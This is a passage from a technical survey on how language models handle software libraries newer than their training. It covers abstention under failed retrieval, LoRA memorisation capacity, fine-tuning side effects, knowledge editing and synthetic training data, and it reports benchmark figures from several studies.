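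DeclineCraft also distinguishes between inventing an answer and denying that the item exists. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the index predates the item. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8. Qwen3 32B searched the index and replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. Gemma 4 31B replied that the retrieved text did not contain the answer, the only one of the three responses that counts as correct. In software, a model whose index covers only pandas 2 could make the same kind of denial by telling a user that `pandas.col`, which is new in pandas 3.0, does not exist. This could be more damaging than an invented parameter, since the user may never try the function and so never see an error.

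Telling models to abstain does not reliably stop them from answering without evidence. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed 12 open models with up to 32 billion weights to reply "unanswerable" when the supplied documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, and some also refused many answerable questions. Phi-4 had the lowest rate of unsupported answers (40.0%) but refused 18.3% of the answerable questions. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the unanswerable questions and refused 11.7% of the answerable ones.

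Training models to abstain involves a similar trade-off. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain can match or beat much larger models without that training at recognizing unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested this model and two others trained to abstain, and found that all three also declined more questions they could have answered. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

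### Making the search report a miss

An ordinary search returns its top five passages even if none of them is any use, so the model receives no sign that the search has failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if the search tool reports a miss instead. They deleted from a Wikipedia index every passage that could answer each of 557 questions. In one condition the tool returned whatever passages were left, and in the other it returned a short message that it had found no reliable results. The table averages the results for two sets of questions:

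| Model | Abstains, ordinary search | Abstains, miss reported | Wrong, ordinary search | Wrong, miss reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |

The message worked very well for the two Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's abstention rate to 81%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory and were right without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions. Answering from memory is reasonable for Wikipedia facts, but it would not work for a function released after the model's training. An instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, affected Sonnet and Opus more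 than the message did and raised their abstention rate to 17%.

The tool in this experiment was always correctly informed when a search had failed, because the researchers had deleted the passages themselves, but a tool in real use has to infer this. A detector that used only the search scores, set to refuse at most about 5% of answerable questions, identified 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. Having a language model judge each passage raised these rates to 61% and 71%, but the tool then also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

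A check that needs less computation may be possible. Chen, Hua and Xiao combined three small programs that test whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages suffice when read together. The combined score ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in about 84% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier model given the same question directly reached 78%. The check takes about 37 milliseconds, so a system could run it before every answer.

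### Finding and filling the gaps

The same checks can help a documentation team find what is missing. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient and, if it is not, to list up to three missing pieces of information. Storing these lists with the questions would produce a log of likely gaps. The team would still have to check whether each page is missing or the search failed to find it.

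*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that finds gaps in documentation by comparing a model's answers with engineers' answers. When a user of an internal testing service reports a problem, a model drafts a reply from the documentation, and the engineer on duty writes the actual reply. If the engineer's reply contains something the documentation lacks, another model records a gap and drafts a correction for a person to approve. In one case, a user's analysis job had disappeared. The model suggested plausible causes from the documentation, but the engineer knew that a maintenance update had restarted the machine and that restarted jobs have a time limit, which the documentation did not mention.

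Over 43 days the system processed 499 support requests and found 92 gaps. Masoero then had the model answer 35 of the old requests again with the corrected documentation. Judges who did not know which answer was which preferred the new one in 71.4% of cases. The corrections helped with the requests that had exposed the gaps, but the test did not measure how much they would help with new ones. A separate component that monitors code changes found no gaps during the trial, so finding gaps depended almost entirely on someone noticing a problem first.

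When official pages have no examples, a team can generate them. GPT-5-mini wrote the examples in NovelAPIBench from each function's documentation and signature, and 88.4% of them ran successfully. In Liu and colleagues' search experiment, adding these examples to an index of signatures raised pass@1 from 25.6% to 49.4%, while adding source code instead raised it to 35.9%. Once the index had examples, adding source code gave no further improvement (47.7%), so source code is most useful as a substitute when nobody can produce working examples.

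A program can also get information directly from the library installed on the user's computer. Python's built-in `inspect` module reads the signatures, documentation and source code of installed functions, and *CODESYNC* (2025) uses it to compile lists of a library's functions automatically. This fills gaps in an index before anyone updates a web page, but it cannot supply explanations the developers never wrote.

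The model can look up what it needs itself while it works. In *I-PTC* (2026), it types the name of an interface followed by two question marks to see the available methods, then does the same with one method to see its parameters. The prompt therefore contains only the descriptions the model has requested, which reduces the number of distractors. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) lets a model request a function's documentation. The model can also request the type and sample values of a variable in the running program, which are not in any manual.

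Coding agents, models that search files, run code and revise their work over many steps, often inspect libraries in this way. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) found that in 38% to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, agents searched the library's files, read some source code and then searched again. But with the least detailed instructions, agents never touched the library in 23.7% of trials, even though they had access to it. More detailed instructions reduced this to almost zero. Some agents also stopped too early and wrongly concluded that the library lacked a feature.

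## What low-rank fine-tuning stores in the weights

A model that could state every function of a library from its weights would need no index, and a missing page would do no harm. An adapter trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can store far more documentation than most libraries contain, but the model often cannot use that stored documentation to write new code.

### How LoRA changes a model

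Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies these lists by its matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed fine-tuning a model by leaving each original matrix W as it is and adding the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r is 16. A is then 16 × 4,096, and B is 4,096 × 16. A reduces an incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Training changes only A and B. The developer chooses α, a constant that sets how strongly the adapter affects the model. Dividing α by r reduces the need to adjust other settings when r changes.

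The number r is the rank, which limits how complicated the change to W can be. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. For example, if B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 4), the rows of BA are (3, 4) and (6, 8). At rank 16, A has 16 rows, and each row of BA can be a weighted sum of all 16.

W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A and B contain 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% as many as W.

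At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves as it did before. The training program then runs the model on an example, such as a programming task with its solution, and computes the probability p that the model assigns to each correct token. The loss for a token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The program adjusts A and B to reduce the average loss, then moves to the next examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

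After training, a developer can add the product of the two low-rank matrices to W, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original, or keep the adapter as a separate file. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved copy from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on two kinds of weight matrices.

The original model still takes up a lot of memory during training, even though it does not change. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced QLoRA, which reduces this memory use by storing the frozen weights with less precision, called quantisation. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block so that its values lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each value to the nearest of 16 permitted values, which four bits can encode. The permitted values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block also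 needs its scaling constant, and QLoRA compresses these constants too, which saves about 3 gigabytes on a model with 65 billion weights.

The program converts each matrix back to 16-bit numbers whenever the model uses it. These numbers are close to the originals but not identical. The adapter uses 16-bit numbers throughout. Fine-tuning every weight of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, but QLoRA reduces this to less than 48, which fits on a single professional graphics card.

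Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA could match full fine-tuning on general language benchmarks if every layer's matrices had adapters. They saw no effect of rank when they tested a LLaMA model on instruction following. But following instructions mostly draws on abilities a model already has, and rank matters much more when the adapter has to store new facts.

### How much an adapter can hold

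*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured storage in bits by training adapters on random text. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704. General knowledge doesn't help predict random text, so a model that does better than chance must have stored something during training. If the trained model gives a whole sequence the probability p, the adapter has stored 704 − (−log₂ p) bits of it, or nothing if the result is negative.

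The longest experiments used a tiny model with 2.2 million weights. A model of this type has attention matrices, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. The table gives the storage after 256,000 training steps:

| Weights trained | Number | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
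| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

As the rank increases, total storage grows faster than the number of weights. With nearly the same number of weights, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored about 50% more than one on the attention matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits per weight against 0.53), although the attention adapter was sensitive to the training settings. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and copying that choice leaves relatively little room for facts.

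These figures allow a rough estimate for software documentation. A rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the lower end of the measurements, Tan and colleagues calculate that the adapter could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. The lists of required and optional arguments that Jain and colleagues gave their models averaged 53 tokens. At 17 bits per token, enough to distinguish about 131,000 tokens, an average list takes 901 bits. The adapter could therefore hold about 89,000 lists, far more than the 2,600 functions that NovelAPIBench started from. Real signatures also consist largely of ordinary words in predictable places, so they should need fewer bits than random tokens. But Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion weights, so applying their measurements to 7 billion is an extrapolation.

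Filling an adapter takes far more repetition than ordinary fine-tuning provides. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 2 bits per weight only after seeing each random sequence about 160 times. In a more realistic test, Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit identifiers in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B and made three passes over the data with a rank-4 adapter. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an identifier that occurred once in the data, 18.9 if it occurred four times and 23.8 if it occurred 16 times. The model would produce the right identifier about once in 4 million attempts with 4.5 bits stored, and about once in six with 23.8.

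Experiments with invented phone books also show a limit that depends on rank. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on names and phone numbers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. As the phone book grew, recall eventually fell at every rank, but later at higher ranks. Storage per trained weight peaked at low ranks and then declined. This seems to contradict the table above, but the two teams measured different things. Tan and colleagues kept adding text until the adapter could store no more, while Back and colleagues looked for the largest phone book a model could still recite well after a fixed course of training. Their phone books also stopped at 20,000 tokens, so the largest adapters may never have been full.

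Since small adapters were efficient, Back and colleagues tried dividing a larger phone book among many of them. The small adapters beat a single large adapter with the same total number of weights when the right one was always switched on. A real system has to work out which adapter each question needs. The team tested this by giving each of 15 scientific papers its own adapter and choosing among them by embedding search, which brought back the search step that fine-tuning was supposed to remove, along with its errors. The results could be worse than with one adapter for all 15 papers.

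The form of the training data affects how much an adapter retains. On questions about those papers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 4.6 to 5.4. GPT-4.1 wrote these pairs, and pairs from a weaker model gave worse results.

### Why a low average loss can hide errors

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually watches the average loss, and it can look good while the model still gets exact strings wrong. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this with long texts and phone books. They found that the improvement in average loss follows a simple formula:

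ΔL = C · rᵃ · ℓ⁻ᵇ + c

ΔL is the fall in average loss, r is the rank, and ℓ is the length of the text. The other letters are constants, all positive except c, which can have either sign. The formula accounts for at least 98% of the variation in the measurements after the team excluded texts whose loss was already very low. A higher rank therefore helps predictably, and a longer text is harder to store.

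A model can have a low loss on a text and still fail to repeat it. If the model always picks its most probable token, it will pick the correct token whenever that token has a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more probable. Below 0.5, it may pick another token. Suppose a parameter name consists of five tokens, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.99 and the fifth 0.3. The average loss is about 0.25, lower than the 0.69 that results from a probability of 0.5 for every token. But the model may well get the fifth token wrong and then continue from the wrong text.

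Xu and colleagues found that a few token positions caused many of the failures. In one set of runs on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of first errors, and raising the rank did not fix such positions. They therefore focused training on tokens whose predicted probability was still below 0.5. With a rank-16 adapter, this change raised the share of phone book entries that Llama 3.1 8B recited exactly from 37.8% to 70.7%. Qwen3-8B, which already recited 84.8% exactly, gained less than two percentage points.

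This makes exact interfaces hard to teach through fine-tuning. A prose answer can still be useful with a wrong word, but a call that uses `half_length` instead of `half_width` fails.

### Training on a function and then using it

Reciting a stored text is also easier than using it in a new program. Liu and colleagues tested this directly with NovelAPIBench, using 296 functions that each had an easy, a medium and a hard task. In each of three rounds, they held out a different difficulty level for testing and trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the remaining 592 tasks and their solutions. As a control, they trained another adapter on the same number of tasks from the same libraries, but about other functions.

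The adapters had rank 64 and covered every layer. The first training schedule lasted three epochs and had little effect, so the team also tried ten epochs with a learning rate, the size of each adjustment, five times as high. The results on 780 new tasks were:

| Training | Documentation in the prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same functions, three epochs | No | 1.9% |
| Other functions, three epochs | No | 1.5% |
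| Same functions, ten epochs | No | 19.5% |
| Other functions, ten epochs | No | 1.9% |
| No training | Yes | 65.6% |

The longer training taught the model something about the functions themselves, because the control adapter gained almost nothing. The model passed 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on, but most of what it learned did not carry over to new tasks with the same functions. An untrained model that could read the documentation solved more than three times as many of the new tasks.

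The gap probably arose because the adapter learned to connect particular tasks with particular solutions. If the task about the audio filter asks for recordings to be split into frames, the model can learn to produce the whole solution without learning when `kaiser_sinc_filter1d` is the right choice or what else its parameters can do. Lack of space cannot explain the gap, because by the estimate above, a rank-64 adapter on a model of this size could hold about 320 million bits, or more than half a million for each training task.

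The experiment is a demanding test of fine-tuning. The training data included only two solutions using each function and none of its documentation, so the model could not learn about parameters those solutions did not use. More varied training data may help. The result still shows that a high score on the training tasks is no evidence that a model can use a library.

When Liu and colleagues added the documentation to the prompt, the adapter trained on the same functions reached 74.6% and the control, trained on other functions, reached 73.1%. This difference could be due to chance. Both did better than the untrained model, so training on other functions can help a model use documentation even though it supplies none of the details of the functions being tested.

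*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with facts in ordinary language. After fine-tuning on questions and answers about new information, Llama 2, an older open model, correctly answered mainly the test questions that most resembled the training questions.

### How new facts affect old ones

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model thousands of factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, with ten different prompts for each. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even across many sampled responses. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

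The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell, in a way that a linear formula describes well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the training set is unknown. If training continues until the model has learned the whole training set, K and U are both 0.5 and accuracy is 36.4%. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts but only a tenth of the unknown ones, accuracy is about 40.1%.

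The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably answered was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Stopping early avoids most of the harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned, which is unacceptable when the goal is to teach the model a new library. In NovelAPIBench, only the longer training schedule had any real effect.

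Newer models have the same problem. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the team left out the unknown facts, so the damage comes from the new information rather than from fine-tuning itself.

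LoRA does little to prevent a model from forgetting known facts, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. The model's answers depend on W + (α/r)BA, so a change that adds a new fact can disturb an old one. Kaplan and colleagues tested LoRA at several ranks, along with other methods that restrict changes to the weights. Accuracy on the known facts was between 78% and 84% with these methods, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning.

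Training only the attention matrices preserved 93.1% accuracy on known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the MLP matrices taught it 94.1% of the new facts but reduced accuracy on known facts to 78.2%. This fits the finding that MLP adapters hold more information. An attention-only adapter is a poor choice for teaching a model a software library, though it may be a good one for teaching a format or style of answer.

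Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

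The team also tested which new facts make a model forget old ones. They invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could start giving wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Places with random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when the team added a million. New facts seem to interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways. The experiment did not include code, but function names are often similar, so a new function could interfere with an older one that has a related name and purpose.

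The mix of training data also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used invented biographies and found that errors rose most when all the facts of one type were new to the model, while the overall share of new facts mattered less. Training made the model attend less to the name in the question and rely more on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of already learned material late in training largely reversed this. For a software model, that might mean including functions it has already learned in the last part of the training data.

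### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact in a model without a full round of training. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) applies it to outdated functions and sets out two of the main requirements. The edited model should write the current function where it used to write the old one, and its answers about unrelated code should stay the same.

To edit a fact, ROME and MEMIT look for the MLP matrices that hold it and calculate a direct change to them. GRACE leaves the weights alone and adds a small lookup table inside the model, which replaces its internal signals when an input resembles an edited example. A third approach trains a separate network to produce the weight changes, and a fourth is ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights can move.

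In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on three code models with about 7 billion weights each. They invented 140 changes to Python functions, so the models could not have seen them in training. One change renames `tuple` to `create_tuple`, and another makes `max` return both the largest value and its position. A version of Python with these changes then ran the models' code. Each model had five attempts per problem and passed if at least one worked.

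Many of the passes came from code that avoided the changed function. With GRACE, for example, CodeLlama passed 41% of the problems in one test but used the changed function correctly in only 13%. The team then wrote problems that could be solved only with the changed function. The models passed 40% to 80% of these before editing and at most 20% afterward, whichever editing method was used. Every score on these problems is a multiple of 10%, so the set was probably very small, but the larger test also suggests that the edited models struggled to use the changed function.

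An interface is harder to edit in a model than a simple fact with one short answer, such as the capital of France, because a function can appear in many programs and changing it may affect the lines around it. If `max` is changed to return a pair, for example, the program has to unpack the pair before it can use the value. An edit based on a few examples may change the function's name in similar code without teaching the model to make those adjustments.

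Liu and colleagues also tried three editing methods on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Without documentation, the edited models solved between 0.3% and 1.7% of 348 tasks. The tasks involved functions other than the edited ones, so these scores do not show whether the edits worked. With documentation in the prompt, none of the edited models did significantly better than the unedited model.

Software updates also require many edits at once. Chhetri and colleagues count 200 interface changes in pandas between versions 1.0 and 1.5. When they applied their invented changes one after another to the same model, MEMIT and ROME reduced the pass rate to zero on all three models, even on problems unrelated to the changes. Another method, PMET, made one model repeat "def", the Python keyword that begins a function. Models edited with GRACE performed best and still passed 81% to 95% of the unrelated problems, probably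 because GRACE does not alter the original weights.

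## Why the diversity of the training data matters

A model can memorise a manual word for word and still be unable to answer questions about it. Training on data that presents each fact in several ways can reduce this problem, but this requires a great deal of text, and few of the experiments on it involve software.

### Reciting a fact and using it

If a fact appears in only one passage of the training data, a model can learn to predict it using any earlier words in the passage as cues, including words unrelated to the fact. Further passes over the same passage strengthen the same cues. After a thousand passes over the signature of `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a model may reliably write `half_width` after `cutoff`, yet be unable to answer a question about the function's second parameter.

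Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorize facts without being able to answer questions about them. Each of their 100,000 invented people had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the data.

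Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. Different wording alone raised it to 41%, and putting the same six sentences into five different orders raised it to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal signals at different points in a biography. When each person had only one biography, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from preceding details such as the birth date and university, which a question containing only the person's name doesn't include. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read nearly all the facts right after the person's name.

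Including questions in the original training data also helped. Models trained on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Rewriting the biographies of only some people also improved the answers about the rest. A software team might therefore benefit from rewriting only its most important pages, although the experiment did not include code.

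### One fact in five forms

Documentation often states a fact only once. The Python library ndonnx, which builds machine learning models from operations on arrays, has a function called `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)`. It returns values from `a` where a condition is true and from `b` where it is false. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B this signature in a prompt, and the model still wrote `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`, which fails because `a` and `b` are missing. Training data could present the correct usage in at least five ways:

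| Form | Possible training text |
|---|---|
| Signature | `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)` |
| Question | What does `ndonnx.where` need besides a condition? The values to use where it is true and where it is false. |
| Code example | `result = ndonnx.where(y == 0, fallback, quotient)` |
| Error correction | `ndonnx.where(y == 0)` fails because `a` and `b` are missing. Supply both. |
| Comparison | `numpy.where` also accepts a condition alone, but `ndonnx.where` does not. |

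The signature helps mainly when the model is already writing similar code. The question connects the fact to ordinary language, and the code example connects it to the variables in a program. The error correction starts from the faulty call, so it can help a model repair its own code. The comparison of ndonnx with NumPy addresses a likely cause of the mistake, since NumPy is far more common in public code.

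### The cyclopts experiment

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, compared two versions of the training text for cyclopts, a real Python library for writing command-line programs. They chose a release newer than their models' training data. They extracted the signatures of 67 functions and other public components from the installed package and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. Their method resembles LoRA but keeps each change so small that rounding the weights to 4 bits restores the original model.

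The first version of the training text contained three signature listings per component. Training loss fell to 0.33, a sign that the model had memorised the listings. But when the team asked questions in plain language, such as what a function's second parameter is called, the 4-billion-weight model answered only 2.7% correctly.

The team then added sentences describing the order of the parameters, such as a list and a statement that a function takes one parameter first and another next. None of the sentences used the wording of the test questions. On the same test, the smallest model now scored 35% and the other two scored 31%, so the training text mattered more than the size of the model. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because the new text was also longer and explicitly stated each parameter's position, which is what the questions asked about.

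The evidence that the models could use this knowledge in code is weaker. In one test, the team gave the 4-billion-weight model the start of a call and compared the probabilities it assigned to several parameter names. After training, it ranked the right name first in 37.9% of cases, compared with 14.3% before training and 10.6% expected from guessing. In another test, the models almost never succeeded in writing a call that set only one particular parameter. The original models also failed this test on Python's standard library, so the result is weak evidence about what the trained models had learned about cyclopts.

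### Adding paraphrases and known facts

More varied training text can also do harm. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on 1 to 3,000 facts the model did not know, such as the name of a member of the band Ashes of Ares. In some runs they added one or ten paraphrases of each question, and in others one or ten facts the model already knew.

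The adapters learned at least 97% of the new facts in every version when trained on up to 500. The table gives the results for 3,000 facts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Added for each new fact | New facts learned | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
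| Nothing | 98% | 57.9% | 29.4% |
| 1 paraphrase | 97% | 60.5% | 31.9% |
| 10 paraphrases | 99% | 44.1% | 30.5% |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 62.3% | 25.7% |
| 10 known facts | 48% | 55.4% | 26.3% |

The adapter learned 98% of the facts without paraphrases, so adding them could improve learning only slightly. The test also included the exact questions from the training data, so it measured recitation and could have missed any improvement in the model's ability to use the facts.

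Training with ten paraphrases per question lowered the MMLU score by almost 14 points compared with training with none. The amount of training may explain this more than the paraphrases themselves, since the number of epochs stayed at ten and the model therefore processed eleven times as many examples. A single paraphrase slightly improved both the MMLU and TruthfulQA scores. Including known facts slowed the learning of new ones. One known fact per new fact gave the best MMLU score after training but the worst TruthfulQA score.

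Even training on only ten new facts, with nothing added, lowered the MMLU score to 61.5%. The trained model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most common answer appeared 661 times. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, but the trained model declined none. An adapter like this would be a poor match for a retrieval system that relies on the model to decline to answer when a page is missing.

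### Rewriting documents on a large scale

Paraphrasing a fact does not connect it to other facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method for making these connections. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes new texts about how two or three of them are related. The team used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) into 455 million tokens of new text.

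Training Llama 3 8B on the EntiGraph text raised its accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. The model answered without access to the original documents. Training on those documents lowered its accuracy. Training on paraphrases raised it, but so much more slowly than EntiGraph did that the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

EntiGraph can state connections that the source leaves implicit, although it adds no new information. For example, the ndonnx documentation says that `ndonnx.multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, and that `ndonnx.asarray` converts other data into one. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not combine these facts, even with both descriptions in its prompt, and passed unconverted data to `multiply`. A text about both functions would state that the conversion comes first.

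Yang and colleagues also modelled why the gains slow down. If each new text states a particular connection with probability a, the chance that at least one of t texts states it is:

1 − (1 − a)ᵗ

A connection that appears in one text in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 texts and a 95% chance in 3,000. Plotting this chance against the number of texts gives a curve, and the sum of the curves for connections with different probabilities closely matches the measured accuracy. The model can learn only connections that follow from the source, so rewriting the documentation cannot supply a parameter that it omits.

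Retrieval still did better than EntiGraph: it scored 60.4%, and combining the two scored 62.6%. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, much more often than the searches of software documentation described earlier.

Later methods have closed the gap. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven fixed prompts to rewrite a document as, for example, a list of key concepts, a case study, a discussion or a teacher's explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages. With 22 million tokens of text, all seven prompts together gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% to 85.5% for single prompts. With 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages, accuracy reached 91.3%, close to the 91.4% that the original model scored with the correct passages in its prompt.

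Using more prompts was not always better. Two of the seven prompts, those asking for implications and for questions that require critical thinking, reached 88.2% with 22 million tokens. But on another set of documents, the same two did slightly worse than all seven. Tang and colleagues also tested an earlier method, SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text. The text became repetitive, and accuracy levelled off at 74.2%.

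Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, combined rewritten documents with questions and explained answers in equal parts. Training on either kind alone remained below retrieval, but the mixture beat it in five of six comparisons:

| Documents | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Stories and articles | Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
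| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical | Qwen3-8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial | Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training and retrieval together did best every time, but Han and colleagues estimate that training a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights to match retrieval takes 102 times as many tokens as the original stories and articles contain. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights needs 813 times as many. The developers of a fast-changing library would have to repeat much of this work after each release.

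Mixed formats can also help when only an adapter is trained. When Back and colleagues added the original text, summaries and rewritten passages to their training questions about scientific papers, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 5.9 to 6.8, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 5.4 to 5.6. The mixture was almost three times as long as the questions alone, so some of the gain may come from the amount of text rather than the mix of formats.

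### Wording, tasks and tools

Training data can vary in its wording, its tasks, and the tools and programming languages it covers. Researchers have tested wording most thoroughly. Training on several wordings of a text works much better than training on only one, as with the biographies, but the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. Han and colleagues found that mixing three kinds of rewritten documents was hardly better than using the best kind alone.

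Varied tasks seem to help a model in ways that rewording its training text does not. When Han and colleagues trained a model on rewritten stories, adding questions about unrelated medical documents improved its answers about the stories, though questions about the stories themselves helped more. Training on questions may therefore teach a model how to recall what it has stored, as well as the facts in the questions.

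Zhang and colleagues tested varied programming tasks with LoRA. Their system, PriCoder, gives a model the documentation for one to five functions and asks it to write a task and a solution. To cover the whole library, PriCoder picks each function with a weight of:

w = 1 / (c + 1)⁰·⁷

Here c is the number of accepted examples that already use the function. A function with no examples has a weight of 1, and one with nine has a weight of about 0.2. The model then combines two or three existing tasks into a new one that needs several functions, and a filter removes faulty examples. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a separate adapter for each library. The second library, numba-cuda, runs Python programs on graphics processors.

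| Training data | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4% | 16.0% |
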